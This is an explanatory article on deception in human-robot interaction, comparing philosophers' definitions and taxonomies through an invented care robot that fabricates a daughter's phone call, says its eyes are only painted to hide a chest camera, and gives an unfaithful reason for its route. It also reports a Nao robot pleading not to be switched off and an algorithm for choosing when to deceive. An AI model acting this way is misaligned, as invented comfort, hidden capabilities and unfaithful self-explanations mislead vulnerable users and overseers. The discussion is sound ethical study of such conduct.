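# Deception in human-robot interaction and misleading explanations from autonomous agents

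## What do social robots communicate, and why do people believe it?

Deception in human-robot interaction occurs when a robot's words, appearance or movements lead a person to form or keep a false belief. The belief may be about the world (that a door is locked), the robot itself (that it enjoys company) or the reason for its actions. Some robots now explain their actions aloud, so the subject overlaps with misleading explanations from autonomous agents, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal.

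A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or expression. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI can be entirely software, whereas a robot uses sensors to perceive the physical world and actuators, such as a gripper or a wheel, to exert force on it. A chatbot on a phone is therefore not a social robot, and findings about one may not hold for the other.

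### Where people meet social robots

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2022) list tutors, caretakers, receptionists and companions among the roles that designers have given social robots. Some of these robots look like people or pets, and others look like no known creature. Developers have put them in classrooms, supermarkets, museums and hotels, sometimes only for a trial.

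The clearest examples from 2026 come from the care of older people. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a wheeled Stretch 4 robot that a university laboratory operates in a couple's apartment in New Hampshire. Several times a day it rolls into the living room to prompt the husband, who has dementia, to exercise, eat, drink or take his medicine. Its face is a screen with googly eyes, and it uses its own cameras and sensors placed around the home to work out who is in the room. In Singapore, about 70 people at four care centres were to spend six months with two small robots, Kebbi and Lovot, according to *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* (The Straits Times). Lovot cannot speak, but it makes baby-like noises and adjusts its reactions to a person's face and tone of voice. Care homes in West Berkshire, England,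 have tried robotic pets.

Social robots can do much less than their users expect. The Dutch researcher Bob Hofstede found that older people expect to hold whole conversations with a care robot, according to ICT&health's article *Bredere acceptatie sociale robots vraagt meer personalisatie*. Most robots cannot yet do this, though developers are adding large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to generate language. Galvez Trigo and Willis judge in *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* that care technology is currently best at monitoring and prompting, and that robots cannot reliably interpret facial expressions. The maker of Stretch kept its robot plain partly to avoid inflated expectations. Its chief executive says in the Los Angeles Times article that a humanoid look sets expectations so high that the machine can hardly meet them.

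### The channels

People draw conclusions from a robot's shape before it has done anything. Clark and Fischer describe the rules of thumb they use. People infer from a feature the ability that normally goes with it, so eyes suggest sight. They also infer one ability from another, so fluent speech suggests that the robot understands speech equally well. Fischer's earlier work found that the more grammatically complex a robot's instructions were, the more complex the instructions people expected it to understand. Such inferences are reasonable about humans, in whom these features and abilities normally occur together, but a robot can have one without the other. Honda's humanoid Asimo can look around and speak although it has neither eyes nor a mouth, while another robot may have large, expressive eyes that play no part in its vision.

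Robots also communicate through movement. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, call movement "legible" if an onlooker can tell the robot's goal from it. For example, an arm that swings wide towards the left-hand cup early in its reach is legible. They distinguish this from predictable movement, which is what someone who already knows the goal would expect. Gaze works similarly, since people follow others' eyes to find out what they are attending to.

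Status lights and sounds show the machine's condition, such as whether it is charging, listening or out of order. Clark and Fischer point out that when a social robot stops moving, a person has to decide whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died, and a small red light may be the only way to tell.

Robots can also use speech to greet, remind, answer and explain. A listener can easily check a robot's claim that the kettle is on, but can rarely check its explanation of why it stopped in the doorway, because few people can inspect its software. Mazzola and colleagues consider LLMs promising for generating explanations, but warn that these explanations can be both convincing and wrong.

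### Why people respond socially to machines

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, trace it to both designers and users. Designers supply cues such as a name, a synthetic voice or the word "I", and users interpret those cues with habits of mind that evolved for dealing with other people. The framework paper *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* makes the same distinction in its title. Because users make their own inferences from a robot's humanlike features, two people can draw quite different conclusions from the same machine.

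The review *Anthropomorphizing Technology* sets out a widely cited theory, by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, of why people see minds in machines. People know what it is like to be human far better than they know how any machine works, so they start from their own experience when they guess at what goes on inside one. They do this more when they want company or want to understand and predict their surroundings. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports that eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger the tendency. If the theory is right, a lonely person with an unfamiliar talking robot is especially likely to see a mind in it, and many of the people for whom companies design care robots fit that description.

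People who know they are dealing with a machine still behave as though it were a person. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford proposed that they do so automatically, because the human brain evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially and it responds to social cues whatever their source. The theory is called "Computers Are Social Actors". In its founding experiment, from 1994, people took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer that then praised its own teaching. Those who rated the computer on the same machine gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical machine next door gave it 4.5, as if politeness kept the first group from criticising the computer directly.

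The original experiment compared two groups of ten. When Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people, both groups gave average ratings of 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that the effect holds only while a technology is new, and cites a similar decline with a physical robot: children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. The replication also has a weakness, because people today may assume that two computers in one laboratory share data, and so may have been polite on both. The result undermines the claim that everyone always responds socially to machines, and does so automatically, but a study of desktop computers doesn't show that people have stopped responding socially to robots.

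People can respond strongly to a physical robot. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with the small humanoid robot Nao and were then told they could switch it off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Of the 14 who left it on, eight said they had felt sorry for it, and six said they had not wanted to act against its will. The robot had no will, and an experimenter in another room controlled the whole exchange.

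Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour shows that people believed Nao was afraid. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a paper on how people react to the abuse of robots, reports a proposal that people respond through both a "mindless" process, which strong human-like cues trigger on their own, and a "mindful" one, in which people knowingly project human qualities onto a machine that offers few cues. Clark and Fischer argue instead that people treat a social robot as a depiction, much like a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy, and play along with the character while knowing that it is a machine. In one of their cases, a Danish woman returned an armless robot's "Cheers!" and raised her glass to it, then a moment later turned away to talk about it in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of a person.

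The depiction account also explains some answers from children that seem contradictory. In a study that Clark and Fischer cite, 90 participants aged 9 to 15 spent fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot named Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. A child may sensibly say yes to both if "Robovie" refers to the character in one question and the machine in the other. But not all the children were clear about what Robovie was, since 38% would not say whether it was a living being, and one called it half living.

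Eng, Yam and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, reply that the idea of a depiction explains less once the robot is in the room. Visitors to a haunted house know that the werewolf is an actor, but they still scream. They also cite an experiment in which a robotic cat begged people not to switch it off, and people apologised to it and argued with it. Such behaviour is compatible with a false belief about the robot but does not prove that one exists, since people also talk to puppets when they play along, and pity film characters without believing that anyone has been hurt.

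The behaviour also has limits. Thirty of the 43 people who heard Nao's plea still tried to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues recount a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which every participant followed instructions to give a robot the highest electric shock, compared with 40% in the comparable experiment with a human victim. *One size fits all?*, a January 2026 study, used a task that measures small acts of consideration and found that people were less considerate to robots than to one another.

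The practical difficulty with deception is that a robot mixes pretence with fact. Clark and Fischer observe that when a person and a robot kick a ball to each other, the robot's character may be imaginary but the ball and the kick are real. Similarly, a person may rightly take a robot's cheerful greeting as play and its report that the stove is off as fact. But the robot delivers both in the same voice, so the person can't tell from the delivery where the play stops.

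### Terms

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants the hearer to believe, as when a nurse who knows that an injection hurts tells a child that it will not. Deception is broader, because it means causing or sustaining a false belief, with or without words. Someone who leaves a lamp on a timer to make burglars think the house is occupied deceives them. Withholding means leaving out information that the other person would want. A landlord who never mentions the noisy bar downstairs withholds information, and he also deceives the tenant if his silence sustains the tenant's belief that the street is quiet.

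An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why an agent acted or recommended as it did. For example, a navigation app might announce a detour "because of an accident ahead". This explanation is faithful if the accident caused the detour, but only sounds plausible if something else did. Transparency means making a system's nature, workings, limits or reasons available to the people it affects. A simple example is a label on a robot vacuum cleaner stating that it contains a camera.

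Trust in a system is appropriate when it matches how reliable the system is. If a parking sensor fails in heavy rain, a driver with appropriate trust relies on it on dry days and looks over her shoulder on wet ones. Relying on it in the rain would be overtrust, and ignoring it on a dry day would be undertrust. Overtrust is most dangerous in an emergency.

### An invented home-care robot

Later sections return to this invented example. A woman of eighty-one lives alone in a block of flats for older people. A care company has supplied her with a robot about a metre tall, with a round head and two large painted eyes. It reminds her to take her pills, says it is glad to see her when she comes in, and carries a camera in its chest. It also fetches her post from the lobby by either of two corridors and, if she asks, explains why it chose the one it took. It is easier to show that each of these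 acts could leave her with a false belief than that each could count as deception. Whether they count as deception depends partly on whether deception requires intent, and on whether a signal is about the world, a capacity the robot lacks or a capacity it hides.

Suppose the robot says, "You have not taken your two o'clock pill." It relies on a sensor on the lid of the pillbox, but today she took the pill from a spare packet. She is forgetful, so she believes the robot and takes another, which could put her in hospital. Nobody lied to her, but she formed a false belief about the world outside the robot.

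When a social robot tells a user that it is glad to see her, she may come to believe that it has feelings or that it missed her. She may instead take the greeting as she would a puppet's, in which case she believes nothing false.

The camera raises a different problem because the robot has an ability that she overlooks. When it docks for the night, its head tilts down as if it were asleep, but the camera in its chest keeps sending pictures to the care company. She undresses in front of it because she thinks it cannot see her. Real users make similar assumptions. An 80-year-old woman with dementia told The Straits Times that with Lovot she did not have to worry about her words reaching other people. Nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that they did, but the robots in that study do collect data through built-in cameras, and people can easily assume that a companion that cannot speak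 also cannot pass anything on.

Finally, she asks why it took the garden corridor, and it answers that this way is shorter. That is true, but the robot's route-planning software did not use distance on this trip. It avoided the other corridor because the robot's wheels had slipped on the carpet there. The true answer has given her a false belief about why the robot acted. She will expect it to come down the carpeted corridor whenever that is the quicker way to reach her, including if she falls there.

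## What counts as deception by a robot?

The woman in the invented example can form a false belief in several ways, and scholars disagree about which of them count as deception. Some look for an intention to mislead, some look for a hidden purpose, and others consider only what she ends up believing.

Four incidents in her building help compare their definitions. In the common room, a resident with dementia strokes Paro, a furry robot seal used for therapy in care homes, and takes it for a live animal. Upstairs, the woman's robot tells her that she has not taken her pill when she has, because the sensor on her pillbox has jammed. Later, when she sounds low, the robot says that her daughter rang while she was asleep. Nobody rang, but the care company programmed the robot to offer this kind of comfort. At bedtime she asks whether it can see her undress, and it answers that its eyes are only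 painted. This is true, but its camera is in its chest. The company wrote the answer to keep customers from asking for the camera to be switched off.

### An intended false belief

Philosophers have mostly defined deception by the deceiver's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), by James Mahon, gives the traditional definition, that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition is too broad because it leaves out intention. Under it, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive, and so would a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a listener who thinks of C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers, including Thomas Carson, therefore use "deceive" only for intentional cases and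 "mislead" for both intentional and accidental ones.

Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception. A person can also deceive by stating a truth that implies something false.

Philosophers have loosened the traditional definition. Under Carson's version, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe deceives his friend if he convinces her that it is safe and it is actually dangerous. Another version includes causing someone to keep a false belief they already have. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan go furthest, counting it as deception to let someone go without a true belief, even unintentionally. Mahon's article gives an objection to this breadth, which is that deception has to leave someone mistaken and not just ignorant. A person who thinks the capital of Estonia is Riga is mistaken, but a person who doesn't know the capital is only ignorant.

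The traditional definition fits robots badly because it requires the deceiver to have an intention and a belief. Müller holds that robots cannot at present mean what they say, and if he is right, no robot has ever deceived anyone in this sense. Danaher points out in *Robot Betrayal* that critics accuse robots of deceiving people about whether they have intentions, beliefs and desires. Oddly, the traditional definition makes it impossible for a robot to deceive anyone into thinking it has intentions, since a robot without intentions cannot deceive, and if the robot does have them, the belief is true.

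One repair is to look for the intention in people. The care company meant the woman to believe in the phone call and to think that the robot could not see her, so the company deceived her both times. But if a large language model had made up the phone call mid-conversation, nobody would have chosen those words or wanted her to believe them. The definition would then no longer apply, although she would be just as wrong about her daughter. The bridge case does not close this gap, because the man still wants his friend to think the bridge is safe, even though he has no opinion about it himself.

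### Deception without intent

Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, criticised a set of British principles for robotics, one of which forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users. Under their definition, a robot's design is deceptive only if it misleads people into believing that the robot is a real person or animal and somebody intended that belief. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, call this a high bar. Paro does not meet it, since it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is alive.

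Hardly any robot would meet this test, because people rarely mistake a robot for a living thing, except briefly. The test may suit questions about a robot's appearance, but it gives no grounds for objecting to a robot that looks like a machine and lies about a phone call.

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that deception needs no intention, and they start from the person who holds the false belief. The edible viceroy butterfly does not plan to deceive birds, but they leave it alone because it has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible. Their human example is doll therapy, in which carers give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia to prompt memories and conversation. The manufacturers designed the dolls as children's toys, yet many recipients come to believe the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some are prepared to give up their own bed so it can sleep. The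 philosopher Sissela Bok supports part of the argument, because she holds that someone who passes on false information in good faith does not lie but may still deceive.

The dolls are better evidence than the butterfly that deception can occur without a purpose. A butterfly intends nothing, but its markings have spread because they fool birds. The evolutionary definition that Sharkey and Sharkey quote also requires a benefit, describing deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Mimicry therefore shows that deception can occur without a mind, but not that it can occur without a purpose. A toy doll has no feature whose purpose is to make an old person with dementia think it is alive. Anyone who denies that the doll deceives has to say that the person has simply made a mistake.

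If every false belief that a robot causes counts as deception, then a robot that misleads someone because of a broken sensor is deceiving them, just as a confidence trickster would be. Sharkey and Sharkey can accept this because they consider deception wrong when it leads to harm, whatever anyone intended, rather than wrong in itself.

Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, also judges deception by its effect on the recipient, but takes the recipient's expectations into account. People normally expect the truth, but not from an actor on stage or in a game built on bluffing, and in some markets a buyer knows that the seller's first price is inflated. Play that both sides understand as play is therefore not deception, but the pillbox case still is, because the woman expected a true report and got a false one.

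More recently, Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Are social robots inherently deceptive?*, suggest a working definition of deception as the result of a mismatch between ordinary people's mental models of robots and scientific ones. In an exploratory study, they adapted a standard psychological test to a robot that was neither social nor humanoid. People readily attributed mental states to it, including false beliefs, although nobody had told them a misleading story about it. The researchers call this support provisional. If they are right, even an industrial machine may deceive the people who watch it. But their definition makes deception depend on how much the public knows, so an unchanged robot could stop deceiving people once they learned more about robots. The definition also leaves out the invented phone call, which gives the woman a false belief about her daughter and not about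 robots.

### Broken norms and ulterior ends

In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac ask what software would need to recognise a deceiver. They start from the standing norms of conversation, many of which come from the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers should be truthful, informative, relevant, clear and polite. When these norms conflict, a speaker ranks them and satisfies as many as possible. A speaker deceives when another goal, an ulterior motive, outranks the norms.

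Isaac and Bridewell give the example of a used-car salesman who says that a car's wheels are in great condition. If he believes they aren't, he is lying. If he has no idea, he is "bullshitting", the philosophers' term for speaking without regard for the truth. If the wheels are fine, he may be "paltering", using a truth to draw attention away from the car's other faults. In each case he cares more about selling the car than informing the buyer. Danaher adds that Isaac and Bridewell also count "pandering", which is bullshitting to flatter a particular audience.

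This explains why the answer about painted eyes is deceptive even though it is true. It breaks the norm of relevance to keep the camera running. There was no such motive behind the pillbox report, so it is only a mistake. Isaac and Bridewell, in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, also distinguish ignorant speakers from deceptive ones.

A kind lie is harder to classify. In one of Bridewell and Isaac's examples, Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair says he is the best. They treat this as a conflict between norms, in which politeness outranks truthfulness, and not as deception proper. By the same reasoning, the robot's story about the phone call would not be deception if comforting a lonely person is a norm of friendly conversation, but it would be if the company told the story to reduce calls to its night staff. The woman hears the same sentence and believes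 the same falsehood in both cases. Will also believes his friend, and he auditions on television, where the judges laugh until they cry, so it is hard to accept that a polite lie deceives nobody.

Danaher extends the account from speech to appearance and movement. By his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a statement or a humanlike cue, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, usually because the signal is false or misleading. This use must also serve an ulterior end of either the robot or a third party. A robot can have such an end without having a mind, since even a simple algorithm has an output that it "aims" to produce. The end can also be benign, so the phone call counts as deception even if the company wanted only to cheer the woman up.

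The third part of Danaher's definition, the ulterior end, causes problems when robots explain themselves. The woman's robot gave distance as its reason for taking the garden corridor, although distance had played no part in the choice. People expect an explanation to give the real reason, so the answer broke a norm. If the software had no hidden purpose and only produced a reason that sounded likely, then under Danaher's definition nobody deceived her, even though she is just as wrong about why the robot acted. One could reply that sounding plausible is itself an ulterior end of the designers. But then almost any polished sentence from a robot would serve an ulterior end, and the requirement would exclude very little.

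### Sorting the cases into types

Shim reviewed earlier work in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (human-robot interaction) and found that nobody had yet proposed a basic definition of robot deception. Shim and the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed a taxonomy with three dimensions, which *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) summarises as the target (human or non-human), the beneficiary (the robot or the target) and the means (the robot's body or its behaviour).

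Robot deception can be classified by whether the target is human, whether the robot or the target benefits, and whether the robot deceives through its appearance or its behaviour. These choices give eight combinations, four of them with a human target. A security robot might wear fake armour to protect itself from vandals, while soft fur on a therapy robot might mislead a patient for the patient's own good. A robot might pretend its battery is low to escape rough handling, or lose a game on purpose so that a child keeps practising. The same four combinations arise when the target is an animal or another machine.

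*Other-oriented Robot Deception* (Shim and Arkin, 2016) uses its title phrase for deception meant to benefit the person deceived. Taken strictly, the evolutionary definition that Sætra attributes to Arkin and colleagues would exclude a lie that helps only the hearer, because it requires a benefit to the communicator. The taxonomy also has no category for deception that benefits a company. The answer about painted eyes, for example, benefits only the firm that wants its camera left on, not the robot or the woman.

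Danaher sorts cases by what the robot's signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, such as a phone call. In superficial state deception, a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. Hidden state deception can occur without the superficial kind, since the robot that looks away may really see with its eyes. Superficial state deception can also occur alone, as when a robot that can't see appears to look at people. Danaher thinks that ordinary moral rules cover external state deception, doubts that most superficial cases are deception, and regards hidden state deception as betrayal.

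Later writers do not always use these terms as Danaher does. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, describe superficial state deception as misrepresenting a robot's "immediate physical or surface states". Danaher uses the term for cases where a surface signal misrepresents a capacity or an inner state, such as sadness.

Sætra objects that superficial and hidden state deception cannot be separated, because people infer hidden states from surface ones. For example, a robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy, and one that holds its chin and appears to ponder a question conceals its ability to answer at once.

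The chin example is convincing because the robot can answer at once and the gesture hides that ability. The empathy example is weaker because Danaher's hidden type requires a capacity or state that the robot has, and a lack of empathy is not obviously either. If every missing capacity or state counted as something hidden, all superficial deception would also be hidden deception. The distinction matters in practice too, since a woman who overestimates her robot's feelings faces a different risk from one who undresses in front of its camera.

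Sætra's own categories classify deception by its effect on the person. In full deception, someone believes both consciously and subconsciously that the robot is something else, such as a human or an animal, as the resident with Paro does. In partial deception, someone knows that the robot is a machine but cannot help reacting as if it were alive, like a visitor who feels a pang when Paro whimpers.

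It is doubtful whether partial deception is deception, since the visitor may believe nothing false. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that humanlike cues trigger emotional reactions directly, without any false belief. Sætra can count the visitor as deceived only by treating a subconscious reaction as a kind of belief or by dropping the requirement that deception involves belief.

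Esposito and colleagues combine the schemes. They accept Sætra's objection, so they merge superficial and hidden state deception into a single category, deception about the robot, and keep external state deception separate. They divide each category into showing something false and hiding something true. A robot can show something false by imitating someone, inventing an alternative reality or diverting attention. It can hide something true by making it invisible, disguising it or creating confusion around it.

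Their definition also affects which evidence they review. They acknowledge that robots often deceive unintentionally, but their review of experiments includes only behaviour that researchers deliberately programmed and explicitly called deceptive. It therefore excludes accidents like the jammed pillbox and beliefs that nobody planned to create.

### The four cases compared

None of these writers discusses all four incidents, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions. Shim and Arkin's scheme is left out because it classifies deceptions but doesn't provide a test for whether something is deception.

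| Definition | Seal taken for a live one | Jammed pillbox sensor | Invented phone call | "My eyes are only painted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended false belief (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | No | No | Yes, by the company | Yes, by the company |
| Intended belief that the robot is a person or animal (Sorell and Draper) | No, as nobody intended it | No | No | No |
| False belief, with or without intent (Sharkey and Sharkey) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
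| Misled against expectation (Sætra) | Yes, fully | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mismatch between ordinary and scientific models (Ciardo and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ulterior motive outranks conversational norms (Bridewell and Isaac) | Not covered, as nobody speaks | No | Depends on the motive | Yes |
| Misleading signal with an ulterior end (Danaher) | Arguably, if comfort is the end | No | Yes | Yes |

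The first conclusion about the seal depends on how people present it. If a care worker introduces Paro as a real animal, the care worker intends to create a false belief, so the traditional definition of deception applies.

Definitions of deception differ most over the pillbox, and the better one depends on why someone is asking. A nurse trying to work out why a patient took a double dose needs to know what the patient believed and where the belief came from. It matters little to her whether anyone meant to cause it, but a court deciding whether to punish the company for fraud has to consider intent. A broad definition, which doesn't require intent, is therefore more useful for finding harm, while a narrow one is more useful for assigning blame.

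### Who deceives?

A robot's signals may serve someone the user never sees. Danaher suggests asking of any deceptive robot whose motives its signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play. Cyrano writes love letters on behalf of a better-looking man, and Roxane falls in love with a person who does not exist, a combination of Cyrano's words and the other man's face. The motives behind a robot's signals will often be those of a designer or manufacturer, but Danaher allows that they could be the robot's own, if a sophisticated machine learns to deceive as a step towards some other goal.

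Sætra rejects that last possibility, arguing that a robot cannot own its actions. "Robot deception" is therefore deception by people who use a robot, much as a guest at a masquerade uses a costume. The responsible person may be the producer, the distributor or the owner who puts the robot to work. People remain responsible even when the robot is unpredictable, because they designed it in a way that made it unpredictable. Esposito and colleagues agree that a robot is only an instrument of deception, though they hold its developers responsible. This view can account for a language model that invents a phone call while talking to a lonely woman in her flat. Nobody wrote the lie, but the company is responsible because it chose to put a machine that makes things up in her home.

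A person can lie to other people through a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who enters false answers at a bank's cash machine. A company that scripts a robot's lies also lies through a machine, but to the people who use it. Sometimes the person behind the robot is easy to identify. Müller mentions the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's Geminoids, humanoid robots that a person controls remotely, and describes the presentation of Hanson Robotics' robot Sophia as clearly deceptive for publicity purposes.

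The comparison with a costume works less well for a robot that decides when to deceive, because a costume makes no decisions. Wagner and Arkin (2009) developed an algorithm for recognising social situations that justify deception. In related work that Sætra cites, Arkin and colleagues concluded that deception is most warranted when the two parties depend heavily on each other's choices and their interests conflict sharply. The programmers of such a robot still chose the rule it follows, so they can be responsible for a deception even if they did not know when it would happen or whom it would deceive.

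Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, disputes the British principles' claim that robots are merely tools, and argues that ethical principles must take account of how people perceive them. Because a user may not see a robot as a tool, a manufacturer cannot dismiss the user's false belief by pointing out that the robot is only a tool, though this does not make the robot responsible.

Even if only people can deceive, it can be hard to tell which person did. Suppose the woman had never asked about the camera and had assumed from the painted eyes that the robot could not see. A designer painted the eyes to look friendly, an engineer put the camera in the chest because the view was better there, and an operator watches the pictures in case she falls. None of them wanted her to think the robot was blind. If deception requires intent and only people can have it, nobody deceived her. Sætra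 avoids this result by starting from her false belief and holding people responsible for causing it, whether through neglect or by design.

The person using the robot to deceive may also be someone the user loves. If the daughter asked the company to have the robot report calls she never made, she is deceiving her mother, and the company is helping her.

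## Is a robot deceptive when it seems to feel or care?

When the robot in the invented example says it is glad to see the woman, it signals a feeling that, as far as anyone can tell, it does not have. This is superficial state deception, and Danaher doubts that it usually deceives anyone. Other philosophers think it is wrong even when it makes the user happy.

### The objection

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, wrote about AIBO, a plastic robot dog that showed happiness, fear and four other "emotions" with its tail, eyes and body. Sony marketed it as a friend for life with real emotions. About 90,000 people had bought one. Sparrow suspected that most of them had bought it as a clever toy, and he did not object to that. He objected to the idea, then popular with researchers and journalists, that such robots could keep lonely old people company.

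Sparrow argues that a real dog has experiences of its own, so it can share a walk with its owner and be loyal to her, while a robot dog only imitates these things. An owner could love a robot dog as she would a real one only if she believed that it loved her back. Hardly any owner believes this consciously, so Sparrow concludes that an owner whose love is sincere must believe it subconsciously. She then fails in a duty to herself to see the world accurately. Sparrow calls this duty weak, because some self-deception does people good, but he thinks it applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. In his view, manufacturers act unethically if they intend such attachments, and perhaps also if they only foresee them.

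Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, added a better argument, which does not depend on a duty to see the world as it is. Most people want to be loved, not merely to believe they are, so most would refuse to spend their lives in the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined machine, which supplies convincing experiences of a better life. In the 2002 paper's version, families connect bedridden grandparents in a nursing home to a simulator that lets them attend balls and go skiing. If these imaginary outings do not improve their lives, an imaginary friend does not either. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, again put objective welfare ahead of happiness, and described as a dystopia a future in which robots do all the caring for the very old.

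In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), Sherry Turkle wrote about "relational artifacts", machines that present themselves as having feelings and needs, and worried that people increasingly behave as though authentic emotion no longer had a special value. Danaher quotes her as saying that simulated thinking might be thinking, but "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". A program that simulates addition does add, but one that simulates a storm doesn't make anything wet, and Turkle thinks simulated feeling is like the simulated storm. The user thinks the relationship is mutual, but it isn't. An essay in MIT Technology Review describes how people's standards slip. They first say that a robot pet is better than nothing, because Grandma is allergic to dogs, and before long that it is better than a dog, because it will never die. Turkle has since made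 the same complaint about chatbots that act as therapists and companions, according to Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024).

Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its results. Some of the harms they fear come from believing that a robot cares. A baby left with a robot for long periods may fail to form a secure attachment to its human carers. Older children may miss out on the give and take of friendship and come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them. An older person may neglect her friends for the robot or grow anxious about it, and her family may visit less because they think she has company. Other harms come from overestimating what a robot understands. An understaffed school might let a robot judge children's behaviour, or parents might trust one to recognise whether a child is cutting paper with scissors or poking them into a toaster.

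Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that much of this is speculation, since leaving babies in the care of robots as an experiment would be unethical. They rely on studies of Romanian orphans who had grown up with little human contact, and on Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys had only wire or cloth "mothers". These studies show how badly the young do without living carers, but not that pretended emotion is harmful, because a machine that never pretended to feel anything would leave a baby just as alone. The pretence matters if it persuades the parents that the baby has company, but then the robot has deceived the parents. The evidence that children become attached to robots is more direct, since toddlers at one day-care centre bonded with one over five months, but attachment is not in itself a harm.

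### Three charges in one

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2011), distinguishes three objections to emotional robots: that they intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not.

He quickly dismisses the first claim, which concerns intent to deceive. Today's robots have no intentions, and their designers mostly want the robots to be easy to communicate with. He also argues that intending to deceive isn't always wrong, since nobody minds showing small children films with talking bears.

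The second complaint depends on what "unreal" means. If it means that the emotion has an artificial source, the complaint is true, but Coeckelbergh doubts that it matters, because people happily respond to the emotions of characters in films and games. If it means that the emotion expresses no inner self, the critic has to show that human emotions do express one. Coeckelbergh points out that Buddhist and other Eastern traditions do not rely on the idea of an inner self, and that the ideal of emotional authenticity is a fairly recent, Romantic one. This does little to answer the critic's worry that the robot feels nothing, because a Buddhist can deny that there is a self behind grief without denying that grief hurts.

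Coeckelbergh responds to the third complaint with phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. A robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to rank the first appearance above the second. He therefore questions the critic's sharp line between what the robot really is and what it seems to be.

The two appearances, however, lead to different expectations. A companion who worried about the woman would notice that she had not eaten for two days, but a machine that plays a worried phrase at six every evening would not. She will predict its behaviour correctly if she sees it as a machine, but may wait for help that never comes if she sees it as a companion. Coeckelbergh's reply therefore works for a greeting she merely enjoys, but not for a show of concern she relies on.

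He also accuses the critics of paternalism, because they tell people who get on well with a robot that their experience is an illusion. Sparrow and Sparrow had already suggested avoiding this by asking the people concerned. They proposed a "deliberative poll", in which a representative group of older people would question roboticists and their critics at length and then choose between robots and realistic alternatives, such as fewer hours of human care. They expected the group to reject robots in most caring roles. Their evidence was thin and mixed. Older people in one trial had liked the robot they were testing, but a preliminary survey about future robots had found little enthusiasm for robot carers.

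Coeckelbergh advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid provoking the objection for now. He also agrees with Sparrow and Sparrow that using a robot to reduce human contact is a moral problem. In the long run, he would ask whether a robot's emotional response is appropriate to the situation rather than whether it is authentic.

### Affection without a false belief

Sparrow's argument depends on inferring a subconscious false belief from sincere affection, and several writers reject that inference. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno argues that attachment to a robot pet need not be sentimental, drawing on an old puzzle about fiction. Readers grieve for Anna Karenina although they know that she never lived. If they can do so without subconsciously believing that she was real, owners can feel affection for AIBO without subconsciously believing that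 it loves them.

Clark and Fischer's account of robots as depictions explains how this could work, since the woman can enjoy the character's welcome while knowing that the machine feels nothing. Coeckelbergh later compared robots to stage magic, with the designer as the magician and the user as someone who helps create the illusion and may know it is a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey, who discuss this account, accept it for an audience that knows something about robots, but think it less likely to hold for very young children or for older people with cognitive problems. People also choose to go to a magic show and go home afterwards, whereas a care robot may arrive because a daughter or a council ordered it, and it performs every day.

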